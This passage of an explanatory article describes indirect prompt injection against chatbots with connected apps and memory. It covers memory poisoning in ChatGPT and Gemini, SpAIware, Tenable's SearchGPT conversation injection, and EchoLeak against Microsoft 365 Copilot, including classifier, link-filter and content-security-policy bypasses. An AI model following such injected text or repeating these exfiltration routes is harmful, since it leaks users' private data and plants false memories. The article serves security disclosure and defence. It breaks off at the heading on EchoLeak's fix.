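# Zero-click prompt injection through connected apps and memory in chatbots

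## How chatbots read connected apps, keep memories and follow text

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that generates text one fragment at a time, based on all the text before it. In its first months on the market, ChatGPT could use only what the user typed and what the model had learned in training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitors have since added two features. Connected apps are outside services, such as Gmail or Google Drive, that the chatbot may read or act in for the user; OpenAI used to call them "connectors". Memory is information that the chatbot stores about a user and supplies to the model in later conversations.

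Connected apps and memory both give the model text that the user did not write and may never have seen. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send text to their inbox, and if that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. These instructions may cause the chatbot to send private data to the attacker (exfiltration), or to store a false fact or standing instruction from the attacker in its memory (memory poisoning).

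The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. The user is the victim of the prompt injections discussed here, whereas in jailbreaking, which Willison treats separately, a person directly tricks a model into breaking its maker's rules.

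### How a question becomes a search

Nora, an invented user, manages rented flats and has connected Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive to her chatbot. Twelve emails have come in since midnight, and she has opened three. At nine o'clock she asks the chatbot to summarise today's email.

The model can only write text and cannot open Gmail itself, so developers list tools at the top of the conversation, such as a mail search, with a note on what each tool does and what input it takes. After Nora's request, the model writes a tool call, a short structured line requesting messages received today. Ordinary software outside the model reads that line, runs the search in Nora's account under the permission she gave when she connected it, and adds the results to the context window, which holds all the text the model can use when it writes a reply. The model then runs again on the longer text and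 writes the summary. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a similar test assistant for *Not what you've signed up for*, with tools for web search, email, contacts and note-keeping. Commercial products add other software around this loop, which their makers describe only in outline, but as far as outsiders can tell, the steps happen in the same order.

The software fetches the text of all twelve emails, including the nine Nora has not opened. The model can also receive text that her screen would not show. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when a human visitor could not see them.

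Users can partly control when the chatbot reads. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists permission settings that run from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", which is available only for eligible apps or accounts. These settings determine when ChatGPT stops to ask, but what it can reach depends on the access granted at connection and, in a workplace, on the administrator. Asking before reading would do little to protect Nora, because she wants the chatbot to read her mail and the request for approval comes before anyone knows what the mail contains.

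In workplaces, the search may use a synced copy of the content instead of the live account. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an administrator can have ChatGPT index selected content in advance, and restricting direct app actions does not necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from that copy.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Before each run, software cuts the contents of the context window into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and joins them into one sequence. The maker's standing instructions usually come first. Some memories may follow, then Nora's request, then twelve emails. Willison says everything gets "glued together", and the model computes each new token from the whole sequence.

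Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and where a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give the user's words more authority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate, and the priority given to the user's words is a learned statistical tendency that unfamiliar phrasing can defeat. Database programmers dealt with SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. A language model receives both in a single input, and nothing inside it reliably keeps them separate.

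Whether a sentence counts as data or as a command also depends on what the user wants. If Nora asks the chatbot to do whatever the plumber's email asks for, a sentence in that email becomes a legitimate instruction. The model has to infer what the user wants from the same sequence that contains the attacker's text.

Willison points out that these systems do not behave identically from one run to the next, so a model may ignore an injected instruction once and follow it the next time. Developers can make the model less likely to follow such instructions by telling it to ignore them, but this does not eliminate the risk. An attacker who fails with one wording can easily try another in a new email.

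Prompt injection is *indirect* when the injected text comes from content the model reads, not from the user. Greshake and colleagues first described the idea in full in February 2023, when most people took prompt injection to mean tricks that users typed into their own chatbots. They argued that having a model process retrieved text is much like running a stranger's program. An attacker could plant the text on a page that a search will find, email it to the victim, or persuade the victim to paste it in.

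The researchers tested the idea on Bing Chat and on assistants they built themselves, some of them using OpenAI's GPT-4. In one test, an assistant read an email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the injected text to them, which is how a computer worm spreads. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but followed similar text from a web page because its filter covered only the user's side. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but they didn't measure success rates over many trials, and the email assistant handled prepared messages rather than real accounts. Later researchers had to measure how often the attack works against particular products.

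### What "zero-click" and "one-click" mean

A zero-click attack requires no action by the victim on the attacker's content, while a one-click attack requires one, such as opening a link or sharing a file with the chatbot. Both terms come from older work in computer security, where a zero-click attack can take over a phone as soon as a message arrives.

The term is used more loosely for chatbots, since most "zero-click" attacks on them still need the user to ask the chatbot something. A stranger's email can sit in Nora's inbox for a week without any effect. It enters the context window when she asks for a summary, or when another question triggers a search that returns it. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, is zero-click in this sense. The victim doesn't have to open the message or even know it exists, so the usual advice to leave suspicious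 mail unopened doesn't protect her.

Some newer features also remove the need for the user to ask a question. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks, available on Plus and higher paid plans, that run when a new Gmail message arrives. Once Nora had set up such a task, perhaps to log repair requests from tenants, a stranger could start the model by emailing her. A conversation can also receive new messages from a Slack channel that the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. Where the feature is available, ChatGPT can use connected apps to suggest prompts before the user has asked for anything.

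OpenAI limits each task to the access that the app's permissions already allow, and the task pauses if an action needs approval. Users can also restrict a Gmail task to a given sender or subject. A task that reads only mail from the user's accountant is much harder for a stranger to reach than one that reads all mail.

### How memory works

Greshake and colleagues observed that an injected instruction usually lasted for the rest of the session. In a chatbot without memory, it goes no further because the next conversation starts with a fresh context window. Memory can carry the instruction over, because the product writes an item, stores it, and supplies it to a later conversation.

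Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the steps into a compact notation. Let *U* be the user's input, made up of a question *q* and any accompanying text *d*, and let *M* be the store of memories. A writing function *W* takes the input and the existing store and produces new items, so that the store becomes

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*).

In a later conversation with a new input *U′*, a retrieval function *R* picks items from the store, and the model *G* writes its reply *y* from the input and those items together:

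*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*)).

The attacker controls only *d*, the web page or email. That is enough to influence a later conversation, because *W* takes *d* as part of its input, the store keeps *W*'s output, and *R* can pass that output to the model even when *d* no longer appears. The notation is simplified in that its store only grows, while real products also revise and delete entries. Depending on the product, either the model itself or a separate program that follows the conversation writes to the store.

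Greshake and colleagues gave a test assistant a simple store for notes and exposed it to text that made it save part of the attack there. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then began following the attacker's instruction again, which in this harmless version was to talk like a pirate. The attack resumed because of the user's request. If a product supplies memories without such a request, the way it supplies them determines how often a planted memory comes back.

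The simplest method is to put every memory in the context window of every conversation. This works for a short list, since each memory takes up space and adds to the cost of every reply. It also helps an attacker, because a single false memory is present whether Nora asks about a leaking boiler or a tax form.

A larger store calls for selection, and many assistants select by similarity. A program called an embedding model turns each memory into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The new question gets a vector too. Software then scores each memory by the cosine of the angle between the two,

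sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where a value near 1 means closely related and a value near 0 means unrelated, and supplies the few memories that score highest. A false memory about Nora's bank would come up when she asks about payments and stay out of the way when she asks about paint. The attacker therefore has to guess what she will ask about and word the memory to match.

In the third method, another model reads the stored items or past conversations and either picks what looks relevant or writes a summary. A summary may well lose the attacker's exact wording, but it can still repeat a false fact in the same neutral prose as the true facts around it. Unless the developers have kept provenance, a record of where a piece of text or a stored memory came from, neither the user nor the main model can tell that the false fact came from a stranger's email. Products can combine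 the methods, for instance by having one model write a summary and then adding it to every conversation.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do in 2026

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how ChatGPT's memory has moved from a list of notes towards a model-written summary. The first version, from April 2024, kept "saved memories", which ChatGPT wrote only during a conversation and mostly after a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and works out what to keep. The 2026 system builds on that process and revises memories as time passes, so a trip planned for July is recorded in August as one the user took.

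According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT selects what is relevant to a reply and does not search the user's history every time. The older list of saved memories, where still available, seems closer to the everything-in-context method, since OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends it for anything ChatGPT should "always keep in mind". OpenAI does not explain on these pages how ChatGPT judges relevance, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how wide a range of questions would bring up a planted memory.

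Gmail is the important entry in that list for Nora. With memory on, ChatGPT may remember relevant information it read through an app, unless the app or the source forbids it. OpenAI says some app calls, sensitive sources and research workflows can also block new memories, but it doesn't list which ones. Information from an inbox can therefore enter memory, but outsiders can't fully tell when it will be blocked.

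Anthropic changed Claude's memory in August 2026. Its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, each on one topic, that Claude adds to during the conversation and that the user can read, edit or delete. Ordinary chat shares these files with Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. A small number of organisations still use the earlier version, which works by the combined method. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude condenses past chats into a summary every 24 hours, and that summary goes into every new conversation outside a project. Since the change, a planted item could be in place for the next conversation, whereas it might previously have taken up to a day to take effect.

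Claude can also search past chats, separately from memory, for passages relevant to a question, and the user sees each search as a tool call. Anthropic bars some material from memory, including government ID and financial account numbers. This limits what an attacker could steal from memory, but it would not stop one from adding a false preference or a false fact about a colleague.

Google groups Gemini's corresponding features under the name Personal Intelligence. According to Google's instructions, users can connect Google Photos, Google Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Search services and YouTube. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can type in facts for Gemini to save or ask it to remember something during a chat. When Personal Intelligence first rolled out, Android Authority reported that Gemini brings up only the most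 relevant information and does not load everything into the model. This rules out the everything-in-context method for app data but does not show how Gemini selects the information. By June 2026 the features had also reached Gemini Live, the spoken version. 9to5Google (2026) found that it could refer back to earlier chats, and according to Google's support page, it could also use information from some connected apps.

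Users can sometimes see what a reply drew on. ChatGPT may list sources under a personalised answer, such as a past chat or a connected email, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Google says only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used from connected sources.

### The lethal trifecta in one inbox

Prompt injection leads to data theft only when a chatbot combines the three things in Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outgoing channel, meaning any feature through which data can leave the chatbot. An image can provide that channel. To show a picture from the web, a device requests it from a server by address, and if the chatbot has written private data into that address, whoever runs the server can read the data in the server's records. A link works the same way if the user clicks it. Searches can also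 carry data out. Greshake and colleagues designed an attack in which the chatbot persuaded the user to give a real name and passed it on through a search query, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps when it writes web searches.

Nora's accounts show how quickly the parts accumulate. The last column applies only if her chatbot can take the action in question, which depends on the product and its settings.

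| Feature | Private data it adds | How a stranger's text gets in | Way out it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Tenants' bank details, password-reset messages | Anyone can email her | Sending or forwarding mail |
| Google Calendar | When she is away, whom she meets | Anyone can send an invitation with a description | Inviting an outside guest |
| Google Drive | Leases, copies of passports | A contractor shares a document with her | Sharing a file |
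| Web access | Little of its own | Any page the chatbot reads | A web address or image request that carries data |
| Memory | Facts gathered over months | Text that came in through any other row | None of its own |

Gmail alone can supply all three parts. Chatbots are also gaining more ways to read and act: Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) mentions that Claude had gained the ability to send Gmail messages and manage Drive files about a week earlier, in August. The parts can also come from different apps. For example, an instruction in a calendar invitation can lead the chatbot to find a lease in Drive and email it to someone. If each of Nora's three Google apps offers one way in, one body of data and one way out, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes, compared with one route for a single app. The routes are not equally easy, and product makers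 block many of them, but these combinations are why a connection that looks harmless on its own can add significant risk when other apps are connected.

Willison supports the idea with a list of more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. He reports that the makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. An email assistant needs private data and strangers' messages to do its job, so the outgoing channel is the part that a maker can most readily cut. Willison puts little faith in products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three parts together.

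The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but some injections do harm without all three. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results, which requires neither private data nor a way to send data out. Planting a memory also doesn't require a way to send data out.

Memory also removes the need for the three parts to meet in one conversation. Suppose that on Monday, while the chatbot summarises Nora's mail, a stranger's message causes it to store a false note about where she sends her leases. No data leaves the account that day, so a check on outgoing data would find nothing wrong. On Thursday she asks for help sending a lease. The note now appears in the context window as one of her own preferences, without the email that produced it. Deleting that email or disconnecting Gmail would not necessarily remove the note. OpenAI warns that disconnecting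 an app does not automatically delete saved memories or the memory summary. Deleting Monday's conversation may not help either, since Anthropic states that Claude's memory entries outlast the conversations they came from until the user deletes them separately.

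## Planting lasting instructions in the memory of ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). By May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found three ways a stranger's text could make ChatGPT save something to memory. He described them in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

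ChatGPT saved memories through a tool call without asking the user for approval, although a small "Memory updated" notice appeared above the reply. It then automatically added every stored memory to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of each conversation.

ChatGPT had just gained access to Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, so Rehberger wrote a Google document that listed things to remember and referred to it in a conversation. ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. An uploaded image containing instructions had the same effect. Both are one-click attacks, because the victim has to share the file with the chatbot. But someone who asks for a summary of a document has little reason to expect it to change what the chatbot has stored about her. Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories at once, or erase all the real ones.

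Getting the attack to work from a web page took him longer. ChatGPT fetched his test page but did not call the memory tool, and he first suspected a fixed rule in the software that disabled tools once outside text had entered the conversation, whatever that text said. Further tests ruled this out, because when the page also asked for a picture, ChatGPT sometimes drew the picture and saved the memory too. He counted at least two or three successes this way, and described another method, spread over several turns, as flaky. The protection therefore seemed to depend on a model's judgement of the text, which different wording could change. Two or three successes are too few to show how often the attack would work, which other researchers measured only later.

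OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, and he did not know why. The label has some merit, since no data had left the account and the fault lay in how the model responded to text, which no simple patch corrects. But Rehberger objected that a stranger who can add to or erase a user's stored data has damaged its integrity, which is a security matter even if nothing leaks. Also, ordinary software saves the changes to memory, and its developers can make it ask the user first. Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT not call tools automatically once untrusted text is in the conversation, that it always ask before deleting all memories, and that OpenAI cap the number of memories one request can add.

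### The image channel and the url_safe check

A planted memory is more useful to an attacker if it can also make the chatbot send data out. In April 2023, Rehberger had already told OpenAI about a way to do this. An injected instruction could make ChatGPT display an image from an attacker's server, with private text written into the image's address. This is client-side exfiltration, since the user's own browser or app requests the image and so sends the data from their device.

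OpenAI's first defence appeared in December 2023. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a check called url_safe. Before the ChatGPT website loaded an image, it sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified the address as safe or unsafe. If the result was "unsafe", the website did not request the image, so the attacker's server received nothing.

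OpenAI did not publish url_safe's criteria, and Rehberger could not work them out. He made 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and url_safe passed nine of them. With those nine, he could spell out a short word by loading one image per letter. An attacker could extract only small amounts of data this way, and slowly, and OpenAI would see the requests if it reviewed its records of the check.

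A larger weakness was that OpenAI relied on each app to request the server's verdict on an image and act on it. Any app without this step loaded every image. The iPhone app lacked the check in December 2023, and Rehberger pointed out that OpenAI would have to add it to each app separately. When OpenAI released a ChatGPT app for macOS in 2024, that app also lacked the check.

### SpAIware

Rehberger combined the planted memory with the unguarded macOS app in an attack he named SpAIware. He published it in September 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

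Suppose Nora had used the macOS app that summer and asked it to summarise a contractor's website. Text on the site makes ChatGPT save an instruction to memory, telling it to end every reply with an image whose address contains her latest message and ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT writes the summary, and Nora closes the conversation. The next morning she opens a new one to ask about a tenant's arrears. The website is no longer in the context window, but ChatGPT loads all saved memories at the start of a conversation, so it follows the instruction and adds the image to its reply. The app requests the image without checking the address with url_safe, and the attacker's server records the exchange. Every later exchange is leaked the same way, including those in new conversations, until she finds the memory and deletes it. Without memory, the same injection would have leaked only one conversation.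 Rehberger's video shows that the image can be invisible.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the full demonstration in June 2024. In July his original wording stopped working, and he found another that worked. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in version 1.2024.247 in September. He presented the attack at a conference on 20 September, about two weeks after OpenAI extended memory to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users. The website, which already had the check, was not vulnerable to the demonstrated attack, as TechSpot also reported.

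The September update brought url_safe to the macOS and iPhone apps but did not change the memory tool, and Rehberger said that a website or document could still store arbitrary memories. On an updated app, the planted instruction would stay in Nora's ChatGPT memory and ChatGPT might keep adding the image to its replies, but the app would no longer load it. A false memory about which bank account receives her tenants' deposits would still work, since it doesn't depend on sending data out. The planted instruction could also be used again if an attacker found an address that url_safe accepted.

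He found such addresses within weeks and reported them in early October. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, which accompanies his 2024 Black Hat Europe talk, explains that url_safe treated an entire cloud storage service as safe, even though anyone can open an account there and read the log of requests made to it. In the same demonstration, a planted memory made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a public web page at the start of every conversation, so the attacker could change what the memory did long after planting it.

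Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reported that some of these gaps were still open in August 2025. By then there was more to steal, because ChatGPT had been able to draw on past conversations since April. In *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, also on Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported that the system prompt now held a profile of the user and about 40 recent conversations, including everything the user had typed in them. He got this by asking the model to print its instructions, which can produce invented text, but he checked the result on two accounts. SpAIware had collected what a victim typed after the attack, but with the history in the context window, a single malicious PDF could expose what she had typed in the weeks before.

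That summer, Rehberger also noticed that the app no longer visibly requested the url_safe verdict. OpenAI may have moved the check to its own servers, as he had suggested in 2023, but it had not answered his questions about the fix when he published.

### Gemini and the delayed write

Google generally kept Gemini from calling sensitive tools while it processed untrusted content, and the tool for saving memories seemed to count as sensitive. Rehberger bought a month's subscription in autumn 2024 to test this safeguard, and in February 2025 he published a way round it in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red.

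Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein with an injected passage at the start and asked Gemini to summarise it. Gemini wrote an ordinary summary, but near the end it followed the injected passage and added an instruction to save certain facts about the user if he gave an everyday answer such as "yes" or "no". It then asked whether he would like to learn more about Einstein. So far Gemini had only written text, so there was no tool call to block. When Rehberger answered "yes", Gemini followed the instruction in its own earlier reply and saved the facts, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth to be flat.

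Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. The barrier seems to have applied while Gemini was handling the document, but Gemini wrote to memory one turn later, when the newest text in the context window was the user's own "yes", so it treated the write as the user's request. Rehberger had found the technique in November 2023 while testing Bard, Gemini's predecessor, and described it in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, so Google had known of it for about a year when he reported the memory version in December 2024.

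To block the technique, a chatbot would have to treat the whole conversation as untrusted once an outside document enters it. Rehberger recommends this, along with asking the user to confirm before any sensitive tool runs. People who upload documents all day would be interrupted more often, and some would soon approve the requests without reading them.

According to Rehberger, Google assessed the problem as an abuse-related risk with "low likelihood and low impact". Low likelihood is easy to defend for any one user, because the victim has to upload the attacker's document, overlook an odd sentence in the summary and carry on the conversation. Gemini also displays a notice with a link when it saves something. The low impact rating is harder to accept. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual can be significant, because a false memory may influence answers and decisions long afterwards,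 when the user has forgotten the document. Google left open the possibility of a fix in its ticket, and Rehberger promised to update his post if one came. As of February 2026, the post recorded none.

Google did act when saved information could leave Gemini. The security company Tenable reported in April 2025 that injected text could make Gemini write a user's saved details and location into a web address and open it with its browsing tool. The protections against leaks through images did not cover this tool. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google now prevents this kind of exfiltration. OpenAI also responded to SpAIware by blocking the route that data took out of ChatGPT.

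### A browsing model without access to memory

Tenable also found a more structural defence in ChatGPT, which usually opens web pages through another model. This model identifies itself as SearchGPT and has no access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. Tenable checked this with a memory that asked for emojis in every reply, which ChatGPT followed but SearchGPT did not. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes SearchGPT as extremely susceptible to prompt injection, but a hijacked SearchGPT has no private data to leak.

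However, ChatGPT reads the summary that SearchGPT returns. Tenable had SearchGPT end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. These instructions then appeared on ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, with nothing to show that they came from a stranger's web page, and ChatGPT followed them when the user sent her next message. Tenable calls this conversation injection. The same technique could make ChatGPT save a memory, as Tenable describes in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. Tenable reported that version to OpenAI on 30 December 2024. The separation kept private data away from SearchGPT, but SearchGPT could still pass text to ChatGPT, which had both the data and the memory tool.

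An attacker can plant an injection on someone else's website by leaving a comment. Tenable tested this on blogs it had set up, but any reader of a popular news site could post such a comment. If a user then asked ChatGPT to summarise the article, ChatGPT would read the comment too.

Tenable also demonstrated a zero-click version. It built a site about an invented group, the LLM Ninjas, and showed the injected text only to OpenAI's crawler, while other visitors, including Bing, saw a harmless page. When someone who had never heard of the site or opened it asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, ChatGPT searched the web, found the site and took in the injection. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) adds that an attacker could use ordinary search-ranking techniques to move such a page higher in the results. However, a made-up subject has no competing pages,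 so the test does not show how easily an attacker could reach people who ask about popular topics.

To get data out, Tenable used the links in Bing's search results, which are on a domain that url_safe always accepted but redirect to other people's sites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) calls these links, in effect, an "open redirect as a service". Nobody can alter the links, so a single link cannot carry a message that the attacker does not know in advance. Tenable therefore had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by loading the links in order. Rehberger had also leaked text letter by letter in 2023, but only with the few addresses that happened to pass.

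A user might notice strange instructions at the end of a summary, so Tenable hid them with a display bug. The ChatGPT website left out part of the opening line of a code block, although the model still read it. By combining these techniques, an attacker could use a comment under a blog post to reach ChatGPT through SearchGPT, plant a memory, and make every later reply leak data through Bing.

Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o. On GPT-5, its researchers reproduced the attack through search results and the theft of data through a blog comment. They show the planted memory that leaks data in every reply only on GPT-4o. Their report establishes that the isolation and the address check could both fail on GPT-5, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 would have saved the memory.

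### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI fixed some of the flaws Tenable found, but other attacks still worked on GPT-5 in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*. The most fully documented flaw required one click. A link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt, including a request to save something to memory, and the site submitted the prompt as soon as the page opened. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) gives the dates. Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April. OpenAI announced on 30 April that a fix had reached everyone, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had improved the address check and added protections against automatic submission, which used information the browser sends about where a visit came from.

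Tenable's advisories on command memories, search results and the Bing links still list no fix, but their timelines stop in March 2025, so they may well be out of date. All of these attacks were demonstrations, and neither Rehberger nor Tenable reports that anyone used them against an unwitting user.

OpenAI has since developed the address check into Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that an address would pass to a third party. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, if the check finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Checking the contents of an address suits the problem better than a list of trusted domains, which Rehberger and Tenable both bypassed by finding a domain on the list that anyone could use. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in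 New Paper*, on Embrace The Red, Rehberger still sees a practical risk that a developer at OpenAI who doesn't know about the safeguard could build a feature without it. The macOS app was exposed in 2024 because it lacked a check that the website already had.

OpenAI has disclosed less about the memory write. Embrace The Red reported in May 2025, a year after the original finding, that injected text could still save a memory without the user's consent. The attack in Radware's *ZombieAgent* later also used ChatGPT's memory to persist.

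Rehberger advised users to watch for the "Memory updated" notice and review their list of memories regularly. That advice suits the older list of separate entries. OpenAI says the newer memory summary may not include every detail ChatGPT can draw on, so Nora could read it carefully and still miss a planted item. When she wants a stranger's document summarised, a temporary chat protects her better because it does not create or update memories. If she later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may use it to personalise future replies.

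## EchoLeak, the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

EchoLeak was a zero-click attack that began with an email, whereas Rehberger's attacks on memory began when a user had the chatbot read a stranger's document or web page. EchoLeak targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw is number CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.

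Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from Aim Labs, whose head, Itay Ravia (2025), explains it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Two researchers at George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025), later wrote a case study, *EchoLeak*, using public information and without reproducing the attack.

### How the email reached the model

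Copilot answers an employee's questions using the mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats that the employee can access. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but it also searches emails from outsiders.

Suppose Tom works in the personnel department of a company that uses Copilot. On Monday he gets a long email from a stranger and ignores it. On Wednesday he asks Copilot how much leave a new colleague can take. Copilot's search returns the company's leave policy and the stranger's email.

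The attacker cannot know what Tom will ask. Someone who plants a memory in a chatbot that selects memories by similarity has the same problem. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on several personnel matters and repeated its instructions in each. Retrieval software often cuts long texts into chunks and gives each chunk its own vector, so one email can match many questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text. He reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

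He also tested a subtler way to spread copies of a text, by making small changes to the characters. A language model can still read the altered text, but its vector can move a long way. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. Aim Labs did not use this method in EchoLeak because it did not know which embedding model Copilot uses, or whether Copilot uses embeddings to select text at all.

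Accounts differ on when Copilot acts on the email. Goldman (2025) writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot scans email in the background and then follows the instructions. Ravia says the email has no effect until the user asks a question that makes Copilot retrieve it, and Reddy and Gujral also assume that the victim uses Copilot occasionally. The background scanning Goldman describes is probably the indexing that makes later searches possible.

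### The classifier for cross-prompt injection

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Copilot's first barrier was an XPIA classifier, a separate program trained on examples. It was meant to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reached Copilot's main model.

Aim Labs got past the injection classifier by writing the email as a request to its human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Office email is full of requests to collect information and pass it on, and blocking them all would make Copilot useless for email. A sentence that is harmless when a person reads it can be dangerous in Copilot's context window, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is an attack. Ravia adds that attackers can choose from so many topics, tones and languages that developers have too few good examples of real injections to train a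 classifier on.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025), published a month after EchoLeak became public, describes such classifiers as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. Microsoft therefore also tries to block the harm that a successful injection could do. *Grok chat history leak* (Adversa AI, 2026), published in August 2026, gave further evidence that filters can miss disguised instructions. Encrypted text on a web page got past the filters of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then decrypted the text and leaked the user's chats. The attack still worked two months after Adversa had reported it.

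### The link filter and the browser's image policy

The email contained instructions for the model to select the most sensitive information in the context window, so the attacker did not need to know what the company kept in its files. According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the context window, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the employee and the company.

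This is only part of what the company stores. If Tom has asked only about leave, the context window may hold little worth stealing, but if he has discussed a colleague's dismissal in the same conversation, the attacker could get that too. Reddy and Gujral write that the attacker could also make Copilot retrieve more internal data. Ravia's account does not clearly establish this, since he describes the theft of data already in the context window.

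Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim Labs needed another way to get the data out. It first had Copilot write the data into the address of a link to an outside server. Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed external links from its answers. But the answers use Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation to mark links, images and headings, and allows more than one way to write a link. The filter caught the common form but missed a rarer one, which the Copilot page still displayed as a working link. At this stage, the attack still required the employee to click the link.

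To remove the click, Aim Labs replaced the link with an image, for which the filter had the same gap.

The next barrier was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images and other material. The website sends this list to the browser, which enforces it however the model has written the address. The browser therefore blocked requests to Aim Labs' server. The list named about thirty domains, nearly all Microsoft's. Some entries, including those for SharePoint and Teams, covered every address under a domain.

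Aim Labs searched the permitted domains for a service that would forward a request to another server. SharePoint had one, but the victim would have to accept an invitation to the attacker's site first. A Teams service had no such condition and would fetch any address in a request. Tom's browser would therefore request an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server would contact the attacker's server with the private data in the address. The policy restricted which domains the browser could contact, but not what those domains did with the request. OpenAI's url_safe check had a similar weakness, which Tenable exploited through Bing's links.

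Tom's device sent the data to Microsoft, whose server sent it on to the attacker, so the attack combined client-side and server-side exfiltration. A company that monitored only the domains its employees' browsers contacted would have seen traffic to Teams.

Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted Tom to the email. The attacker therefore wrote in the email that the recipient should never refer to it, and Copilot left it out. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

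### The fix and its timing

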